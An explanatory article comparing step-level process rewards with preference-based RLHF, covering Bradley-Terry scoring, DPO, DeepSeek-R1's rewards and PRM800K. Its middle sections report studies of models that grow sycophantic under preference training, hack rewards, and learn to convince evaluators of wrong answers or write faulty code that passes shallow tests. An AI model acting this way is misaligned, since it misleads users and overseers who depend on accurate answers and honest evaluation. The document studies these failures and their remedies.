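# Rewarding the course of a model's reasoning compared with rewarding what people prefer

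## What is rewarded, and who judges it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents, then adjust it to make its answers more useful, accurate or safe. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure gives them scores, called rewards, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring responses. One widely used family of methods bases the reward on people's preferences between finished responses. Another bases it on the reasoning that the model writes on its way to an answer, which a person or a program can score line by line.

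These two families, which researchers often contrast, differ in both the source of the judgement and the amount of text each judgement covers. A developer can choose these two things independently.

### Policies, traces and steps

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which a model commonly handles as "learn" and "-ing". At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole response. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and adjustable parameters $\theta$:

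$$\pi(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1};\theta)$$

In reinforcement learning, $\pi$ is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The size of that piece is a matter of convention. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line of a solution as one action, so their policy takes the problem and the lines so far and produces the next line.

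A trace is the reasoning text that a model writes before or within its answer, and a step is one unit of the trace that can receive its own score. There is no agreed way to divide a trace into steps. According to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), some researchers split traces at sentences or blank lines, and others prompt a language model to split them. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead splits them by a budget of tokens. The choice matters because a single score for a step that contains two inferences cannot show which one failed.

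In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the training cycle for problems with known answers. The developer samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model's parameters towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. The cycle is the same for other rewards. The developer looks for parameters that raise the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$, where $r$ is whatever function produces the score. The model never needs to see a worked example of the desired behaviour, because it already produces that behaviour occasionally and training makes it more frequent.

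### Two choices behind every reward

A reward can be based on a preference or a check of correctness. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) repeats the usual argument for human judgement, which is that preferences suit goals people easily recognise but cannot write down as a rule. A check of correctness needs something to check against. Lambert gives the example of an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer, so a judge must weigh its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. He contrasts this with adding up all the primes below 20, where a program only has to check whether the final answer is 77.

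The unit judged can be the whole response or a single step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) define a score for each in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For a problem $p$ and a trace $\tau$ with steps $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$, the response-level score is $R(p,\tau)$ and the step-level score is $R(p,\tau_{1:i-1},\tau_i)$. The step-level score depends on the problem and the steps up to and including step $i$, but not on later steps.

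Two choices with two options each give four combinations, and researchers have built methods for all of them.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the whole response according to human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked complete outputs from a model. The team then trained a second model to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and used its score as a preference reward. Such predictions usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other.

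Human preferences between steps are much rarer. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) collected them for simulated characters who plan, reflect, talk and act at social events. For each decision a character made, including internal ones such as what to plan or how important a memory was, a language model proposed three candidates, and an annotator chose one or wrote a better one. Eight annotators produced 57,239 preference pairs in four weeks.

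Automatic answer checking gives the whole response one score for correctness, called an outcome reward. A short program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. For example, a model asked to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers gets a reward of 1 if the function returns the right values for a few known inputs, and 0 otherwise.

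The last kind of label records whether each step is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the team used it to train a process reward model, which scores every step of a new solution.

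| Source of judgement | One score for the whole response | A score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Standard RLHF: contractors rank complete outputs (Ouyang and colleagues) | Preferences between steps: annotators choose among three candidates at each decision (Gao and colleagues) |
| Check of correctness | Automatic answer checking: a program compares the final answer with a reference (Lambert) | Step-correctness labels: people mark each step of a solution (Lightman and colleagues) |

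The table's rows separate two questions a judge can be asked, not human judges from machine ones. PRM800K's labelers, for example, were people asked to find errors. The annotators in the social simulations expressed preferences, but they were instructed to judge competence (whether a plan was feasible, fitted what the character knew, and served the character's goal) and to ignore social taste. Their example therefore partly fits the row below, and one based purely on taste would fit its current cell better.

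A comparison between two texts doesn't have to reflect a human preference either. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) selects winning and losing responses by checking their final answers against a key. Step-DPO, as *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes it, compares possible next steps after a correct beginning and targets the first wrong step, so it also checks correctness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to compare candidates for the next step, and each candidate earns a point for every rival the model ranks below it. Some methods fall between checking correctness and measuring preference. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a reward model to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response satisfies a stated principle, which covers qualities beyond correctness.

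What is rewarded and who judges it are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse. The step labels in PRM800K are not human preference data, though Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, write that process reward models are generally trained on such data, which would place step-level scoring in the top row by default. Human preferences can also be about parts of a run rather than finished work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having contractors compare clips of one to two seconds, cut from much longer runs.

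### Why answer checking belongs in the comparison

RLHF and step-correctness labels are in opposite corners of the table because they differ both in what is scored and in how it is judged. Suppose a team trains one copy of a model with each, and the copy trained on step labels solves more mathematics problems. The gain could come from scoring steps, or entirely from judging correctness instead of preference. A third copy, trained only on checks of the final answer, would help to tell these explanations apart. If it does as well as the copy trained on step labels, scoring the steps added nothing that the test could detect.

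In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the judge by training a four-billion-parameter model with either an answer checker or a preference reward. Both scored whole responses, and the prompts and optimiser stayed the same. In this setting, the judge mattered little for mathematics but a good deal for conversation. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the checker raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points over the starting model and the preference reward raised it by 7.2. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the preference reward produced a win rate 12.7 points higher than the checker did when the training questions came from many subjects. They also point out that differences in training prompts confound the usual comparisons, because developers tend to use mathematics prompts with checkers and chat prompts with preferences.

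Answer checking is in the same column as RLHF because both give one score per response, but a preference reward model takes in the whole response, while an answer checker uses only the final answer. For example, a trace that is meant to add the primes below 20 might list them as 1, 2, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. It wrongly includes 1 and 9 and omits 3 and 7, but these errors cancel, so the total is still the correct 77 and the response gets full marks. Moving from answer checks to step labels therefore changes both the number of scores and whether the reasoning is examined at all.

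Lightman and colleagues separated the effect of the judge from the effect of judging each step by using the same judge for steps and whole solutions. They used a large process reward model to supply either step labels or a single verdict on the whole solution, and trained small reward models on each. They trained a third series on checks of the final answer. Only the supervision differed between the three series. Step labels produced the best reward models at every amount of data. Single verdicts also did noticeably better than answer checks, which the team attributed to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The apparent advantage of step labels over answer checks therefore comes partly from a better judge and partly from judging each step.

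### Validity, progress and coherence

A trajectory signal is any training signal that scores the steps of a trace or the changes between them. The signals in use fall into three kinds. Validity signals measure whether a step is correct given the problem and the steps before it, progress signals measure how much the step changed the expected final result, and coherence signals measure whether earlier steps supply what the step needs. Lee and Hockenmaier draw nearly the same distinctions, but they call progress "utility" and have a separate category for agreement with facts stated in the question. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a signal close to that category, which scores each sentence of the trace by whether a body of evidence supports it.

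The faulty list of primes shows how far the three can diverge. Its first step is invalid. The additions (3, 8, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77) are each correct given that list, and each starts from the previous line's total, so the trace is coherent. The false list even counts as progress, because after writing it the model needs only easy sums to reach 77. A step-validity score would penalise the first line, while a progress score could reward it.

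Conventions differ even for validity. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and then labelled every later step incorrect, so they would label the additions incorrect as well as the list. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking validity mechanically where possible, such as by verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than judging how plausible a step looks.

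Progress usually means a change in value, where value is the final reward expected if the policy continues from a given point. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* approximates this with less compute by measuring how much a step raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the highest level reached by any earlier step. A step that repeats known material therefore gets no credit.

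Coherence is the most subjective of the three. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of an incoherent step that reads "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace where no 42 has appeared. They also note that the annotators of two datasets disagreed about whether a trivial remark was a necessary step. Coherence also offers little protection against an early error. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which the steps after a wrong decision stay locally coherent and reinforce it. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the word more technically, adding to the accuracy reward a measure of how strongly each stage of generation influences the next.

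These gaps are common in practice. Drawing on the ProcessBench benchmark, Lee and Hockenmaier report that invalid traces with correct answers reach 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Lightman and colleagues encountered the reverse case early in their data collection, when labelers got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that hardly advanced the solution.

Their labels also show how one score can combine all three kinds. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and a positive step also had to move towards the solution. Their best-performing scoring rule counted neutral steps as positive, which in effect removes progress from the score. So a method's name is a poor guide to what its reward measures, and the labelling instructions are a better one.

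### Information and effect

For any trajectory signal, we can ask whether it carries different information from a preference reward, and whether training on it produces a different model. Researchers can study the first question without reinforcement learning, by scoring the same responses both ways and looking at where the scores disagree, or by using each score to pick the best of many sampled solutions. Lightman and colleagues took this approach to compare step labels with outcome labels, and deliberately did not use either to train the model that wrote the solutions. Answering the second question requires training runs that differ only in the reward.

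According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, process reward models are often better than response-level ones at choosing among finished solutions to multi-step problems. Their advantage is less clear when they supply the reward during training. Response-level rewards sometimes work better there, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

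## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Standard RLHF has three stages: collecting people's choices between finished responses, fitting a reward model to those choices, and training the policy on the reward model's scores. Errors in one stage carry over to the next, and training the policy can make them larger.

### From choices to scores

The responses usually come from a policy already fine-tuned on good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which this policy writes two responses to each prompt and a rater chooses between them. Each record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

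A choice records which response won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a scale by assuming that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if raters choose one response over another three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1), the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

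Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of this loss over all recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the other response, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. In the second case, the next update moves the two scores towards the order the raters chose.

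The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. This matters when both responses are wrong. An answer checker would give both 0, but a rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it above the other.

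### Training the policy on the scores

The policy could now simply chase the highest score, but the reward model is only reliable for text similar to the responses that raters compared. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

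The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to where it started and the less it can change to increase reward. The penalty also helps keep the policy's responses varied, because training on reward alone could reduce them to a single high-scoring answer.

For a fixed reward, the best policy under this objective has an exact form:

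$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula implies that if the reward model matches the raters perfectly, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing one response instead of another by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If raters favour a response by 3 to 1, the policy's odds triple at $\beta=1$ and grow ninefold at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.1$ they grow about 59,000-fold, so a moderate majority among raters can become near-certainty in the policy.

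Training only approximates this optimum. The standard approach subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward model's score and maximises the result with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The developer must run several large models at once and keep sampling new responses.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by solving the formula for the reward:

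$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The difficult term is $Z(x)$, which requires a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

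This is the reward model's loss with $s$ in place of $r$. In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model, with $s$ as the implicit score. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that $s$ ranks incorrectly. Without that weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including RLHF with PPO, on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. But it learns from the same human choices as RLHF and aims at the same optimum, so it does not protect against bias in those choices.

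### What the score covers

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, this layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of a finished response into a single number, and the loss compares the numbers for two responses. The state at the last token can depend on everything before it, so a bad line in the middle of a response can lower the score. But the training data don't record which line caused a rater's choice.

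Unlike a process reward model, a preference reward model has no training target before the end of the response, so its accuracy on unfinished responses has to be measured separately.

The score can also leave out the trace entirely. Many systems write a trace first and then an answer for the user, and a developer may show raters and the reward model only the answer. Training still changes the trace. To see why, split a response into a trace $z$ and an answer $a$:

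$$\log\pi(z,a\mid x)=\log\pi(z\mid x)+\log\pi(a\mid x,z)$$

The policy generates both the reasoning trace $z$ and the answer $a$, and a reinforcement learning update applies to both. If the reward $r(x,a)$ depends only on the answer, training reinforces each trace according to $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}[r(x,a)]$, the average score of the answers that follow it. A careful derivation and a lucky guess get the same credit if they lead to equally well-liked answers. A trace that identifies a user's mistake but leads to a flattering reply can get more credit than one that leads to a correction.

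The Chinese company DeepSeek combined several rewards in the final stage of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Automatic checks scored responses to mathematics, code and logic problems, and two learned reward models scored responses to general requests. The team applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. They applied the safety model to the reasoning trace as well, because harmful content could appear there.

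Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, made the comparisons for the helpfulness reward. It judged each pair of responses four times, with their order assigned at random. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset. Like RLHF, this stage rewards whole responses by preference, but the preferences come from a model instead of people.

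The helpfulness model doesn't see the trace, so clumsy wording there doesn't directly lower the helpfulness reward. Training still affects the trace, because the algorithm applies a single advantage to both the trace and the summary. It calculates this advantage by comparing the output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same question.

The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Their example is a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. Optimising a score for helpful summaries can therefore coincide with worse reasoning, though the run does not show whether the reward did the damage by changing the reasoning trace. According to the updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the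 team also introduced preferences late because the earlier stages had to make the model's reasoning robust first.

Over the whole final stage, the model's scores on two tests of chat responses rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard). Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. This pattern fits a reward aimed at user-facing text, but it is weak evidence about what people want, because both chat benchmarks use a language model as judge. Like the helpfulness reward, the chat scores were based only on the final summary.

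### How a preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is the best-understood failure of preference rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it through the RLHF pipeline and works out when training makes it worse.

A reward learned from human comparisons can favor agreement over accuracy because raters sometimes do. For example, a user might count 1 as a prime and write that the primes below 20 add up to 78. If one response confirms the total and another corrects it, a rater may prefer the first because it feels more supportive, or because the rater also thinks 1 is prime. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after researchers control for truthfulness and other qualities.

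The reward model then learns this preference. We can measure the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, taken over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing responses minus the mean reward for correcting ones. A positive bias therefore leads the reward model to give agreeing responses a higher average reward on that prompt.

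The average log-odds can favour a different kind of response from the one that wins most comparisons. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing response by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth because it is so good. Agreement wins most comparisons, but its average log-odds is $0.9\times 0.41-0.1\times 4.60\approx-0.09$, so the mean reward slightly favours correction.

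Optimisation is the last step. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the starting policy agrees with the false belief and $p_0=1-p_1$ the probability that it does not. Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the KL weight $\beta$ above, so their $e^{\beta r}$ becomes $e^{r/\beta}$. The change in the probability of agreeing is then:

$$P_{\pi^*}(\text{agree})-P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{agree})=\frac{p_1\,p_0}{Z(x)}\,(m_1-m_0),\qquad m_a=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid A=a\big]$$

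Here $A=1$ marks a response that agrees and $A=0$ one that does not. Training amplifies sycophancy on a prompt exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average exponential reward under the starting policy ($m_1>m_0$). If the starting policy almost never agrees, $p_1p_0$ is close to zero and there is little sycophancy to amplify. When $\beta$ is large, so that optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of mean rewards, which connects it directly to the raters' bias.

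Suppose the starting policy agrees with the wrong total 30% of the time, raters favour agreement by 60 to 40, and all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections another. The trained policy then agrees 39% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. When scores vary within each group, strong optimisation puts most weight on the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can amplify agreement even if corrections score better on average.

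Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement received the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team also tested a simple form of optimisation, sampling several responses from a policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean score and fell on the rest.

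Preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, and on most of these prompts the reward favoured correction. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no real pipeline has. The sampling experiment supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the effect, but doesn't establish how large the effect is after ordinary training. The team did find that a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, though this comparison alone doesn't isolate the cause.

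### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

A model can win approval without being right by agreeing with people or by writing persuasively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers. In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The team recruited 35 evaluators to decide whether the answers were correct, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to do the same for the programs, with 10 minutes for each.

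They trained models of about seven billion parameters in three settings. Two were question answering, with one reward model trained on evaluations of that task and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare answers to their own prompts. The third was programming, where they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests instead of learning a reward from human comparisons. This reward imitated the evaluators' habit of trying a few easy cases.

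| Setting | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

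Correctness barely improved in any setting. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540), so less effort does not explain the extra mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

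These results became a common illustration of the dangers of RLHF, but part of the evidence has not held up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) identifies major bugs in the code. The training setup cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the question-answering examples lacked the information needed to find the correct answer, which left the policy little to learn except how to persuade.

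Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. With a newer base model and small changes to make the setup more realistic, the reward hacking disappeared, although the policy still learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, the original result reversed, and RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly. They did not rerun the other two settings, but they found that truncation also affected about 35% of the programming prompts.

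The question-answering experiment with the general reward is therefore no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The programming result remains untested, and because its reward was a deliberately weak test of correctness, it is better evidence about incomplete checks than about learned preferences. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the broader argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their rerun suggests that this incentive matters most when a policy has no good way to earn approval honestly.

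### Better raters, corrected rewards and judges that give reasons

If the trouble begins with raters, collecting better comparisons could help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistaken belief. Using separate raters would weaken that link. ChatbotArena users rate responses to their own prompts, so the conjecture could be tested by having other people rate the same pairs. But careful collection has limits, since the DeepSeek team still saw reward hacking after balancing response lengths and shuffling the order of responses.

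A second remedy leaves the comparisons alone and corrects the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. On prompts that contain one, the developer subtracts a penalty from every agreeing response:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with the primes, the penalty is 0.41 at any $\beta$. This cancels the raters' 60–40 preference and leaves the policy agreeing 30% of the time, as it did at the start. The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may push the policy toward responses that the detector misclassifies. The team did not train a model with this correction, although similar penalties reduced sycophancy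 in earlier trials.

The third remedy is to use a reward model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, instead of producing only a number. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that these reasons are of little use if training rewards only the verdict. In one of their examples, the request was for advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the response that people preferred. o3 counted characters and noticed that the other response was too long, while o3-mini relied on the preferred response's own heading, which stated that it met the limit, and praised its emoji.

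To reward good reasons, Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which human experts had explained their preferences. A language model broke each explanation into separate points, and another matched them one to one with the reasons that the judge wrote. The judge's reward was the product of two scores:

$$R=R_{\text{reasons}}\times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The verdict score is 1 if the judge agrees with the human choice and 0 otherwise. The reasons score is higher when the judge finds more of the experts' points and lists them early. The two scores are multiplied, so the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or if the reasons match none of the experts' points. Both scores are needed; when the team rewarded reasons alone, the judge's verdicts no longer followed from its reasoning.

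The controlled comparison changed only this reward in the training pipeline. For a judge with 30 billion parameters, adding the reasons score raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors and resist stylistic bias, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of harder knowledge and reasoning problems.

The judge's reasons changed more. Before training, the judge recovered 25.1% of the experts' points. Training on verdicts alone reduced this to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. Verdict-only training also increased the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 17.8% to 62.0%. The combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. Verdict accuracy during training was nearly identical under both rewards, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that verdict-only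 training made the reasons worse.

Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy. The combined-reward judge, which judged better, also produced a better policy, most clearly on creative writing. On Arena Hard v2, its policy scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

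The method scores only the judge's reasoning. The policy still receives a reward for a finished response, so it is still uncertain which step earned it. The judge's standard also still comes from people. If experts prefer an agreeable response and explain that it is more supportive, the reasons score will teach the judge to look for the same thing, and none of these benchmarks measured sycophancy directly. Extending the standard takes considerable work because it depends on detailed human explanations. Even the strongest models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points, so they are doubtful substitutes for the experts.

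## Scoring each step for correctness

A process reward model scores each step of a response, whereas a preference reward gives one score to the finished response. Developers train a language model on reasoning traces with labeled steps to estimate how likely a new step is to be correct. What the scores mean depends largely on the labels, and one of the cheapest ways to produce labels measures something other than correctness.

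### From labelled steps to a score

The developer first splits each trace into steps. Lightman and colleagues made this easy by fine-tuning their solution-writing model to put every step on its own line. The next task is to label each step as correct ($c_i=1$) or incorrect ($c_i=0$). The developer then trains a classifier that reads the problem and the trace up to the end of step $i$ and outputs a probability $q_i$ that the step is correct. Training minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

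$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\big[c_i\log q_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is not.

The classifier can be an ordinary language model that predicts one extra token after each step. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning models, that token is a plus or minus sign. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two small layers that output a number in place of the part of the model that predicts words. Either kind of classifier can score every step of a finished trace in one pass.

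Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying their step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of 0.82. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, so a single low score can greatly lower a solution's rank.

Labelers usually stop at the first error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, if a step correctly doubles a wrong number, its arithmetic is right but its result is still wrong for the problem. Stopping at the first error also reduces the labelers' work.

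### Human labels and the 2023 experiment

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. After they discarded quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remained, on solutions to 12,000 problems. These labels make up the PRM800K dataset. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one way of solving the problem. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

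A scorer learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes. The team therefore looked for solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under their current process reward model, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In a smaller simulation, where a large scorer stood in for the labelers, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

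The main test used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the step-trained scorer chose one solution per problem. Its choice had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. A second scorer, trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right, did slightly better than taking the most common answer, but it fell further behind the step-trained scorer as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained scorer chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

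Of the two large scorers, the one trained on final answers had about ten times as much data, sampled at random, while the one trained on step labels learned mostly from convincing but wrong solutions. The team's smaller comparison on matched data also favoured step labels, though Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems.

The OpenAI team used the step scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. But *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like reinforcement learning on step scores. The difference matters because a fixed model reveals only the scoring errors that occur on its ordinary output. Training a model on the scores shifts its output towards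 whatever scores well, including kinds of text the scorer was not trained on.

On the easiest problems, the answer-trained scorer became slightly less accurate as the pool of solutions grew, because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that it rated highly. The step-trained scorer's accuracy did not decline on the same pool. This is encouraging, but choosing among 1,860 samples tests a scorer much less severely than a long training run does.

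### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are slow to collect, so many developers estimate them from how often a model can still reach the right answer. They cut a trace after step $i$, have a language model finish it $N$ times, and check the final answers:

$$\hat v_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_j=a^*\big]$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches, $a^*$ is the reference answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The share $\hat v_i$ estimates the value of the trace after step $i$ when a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

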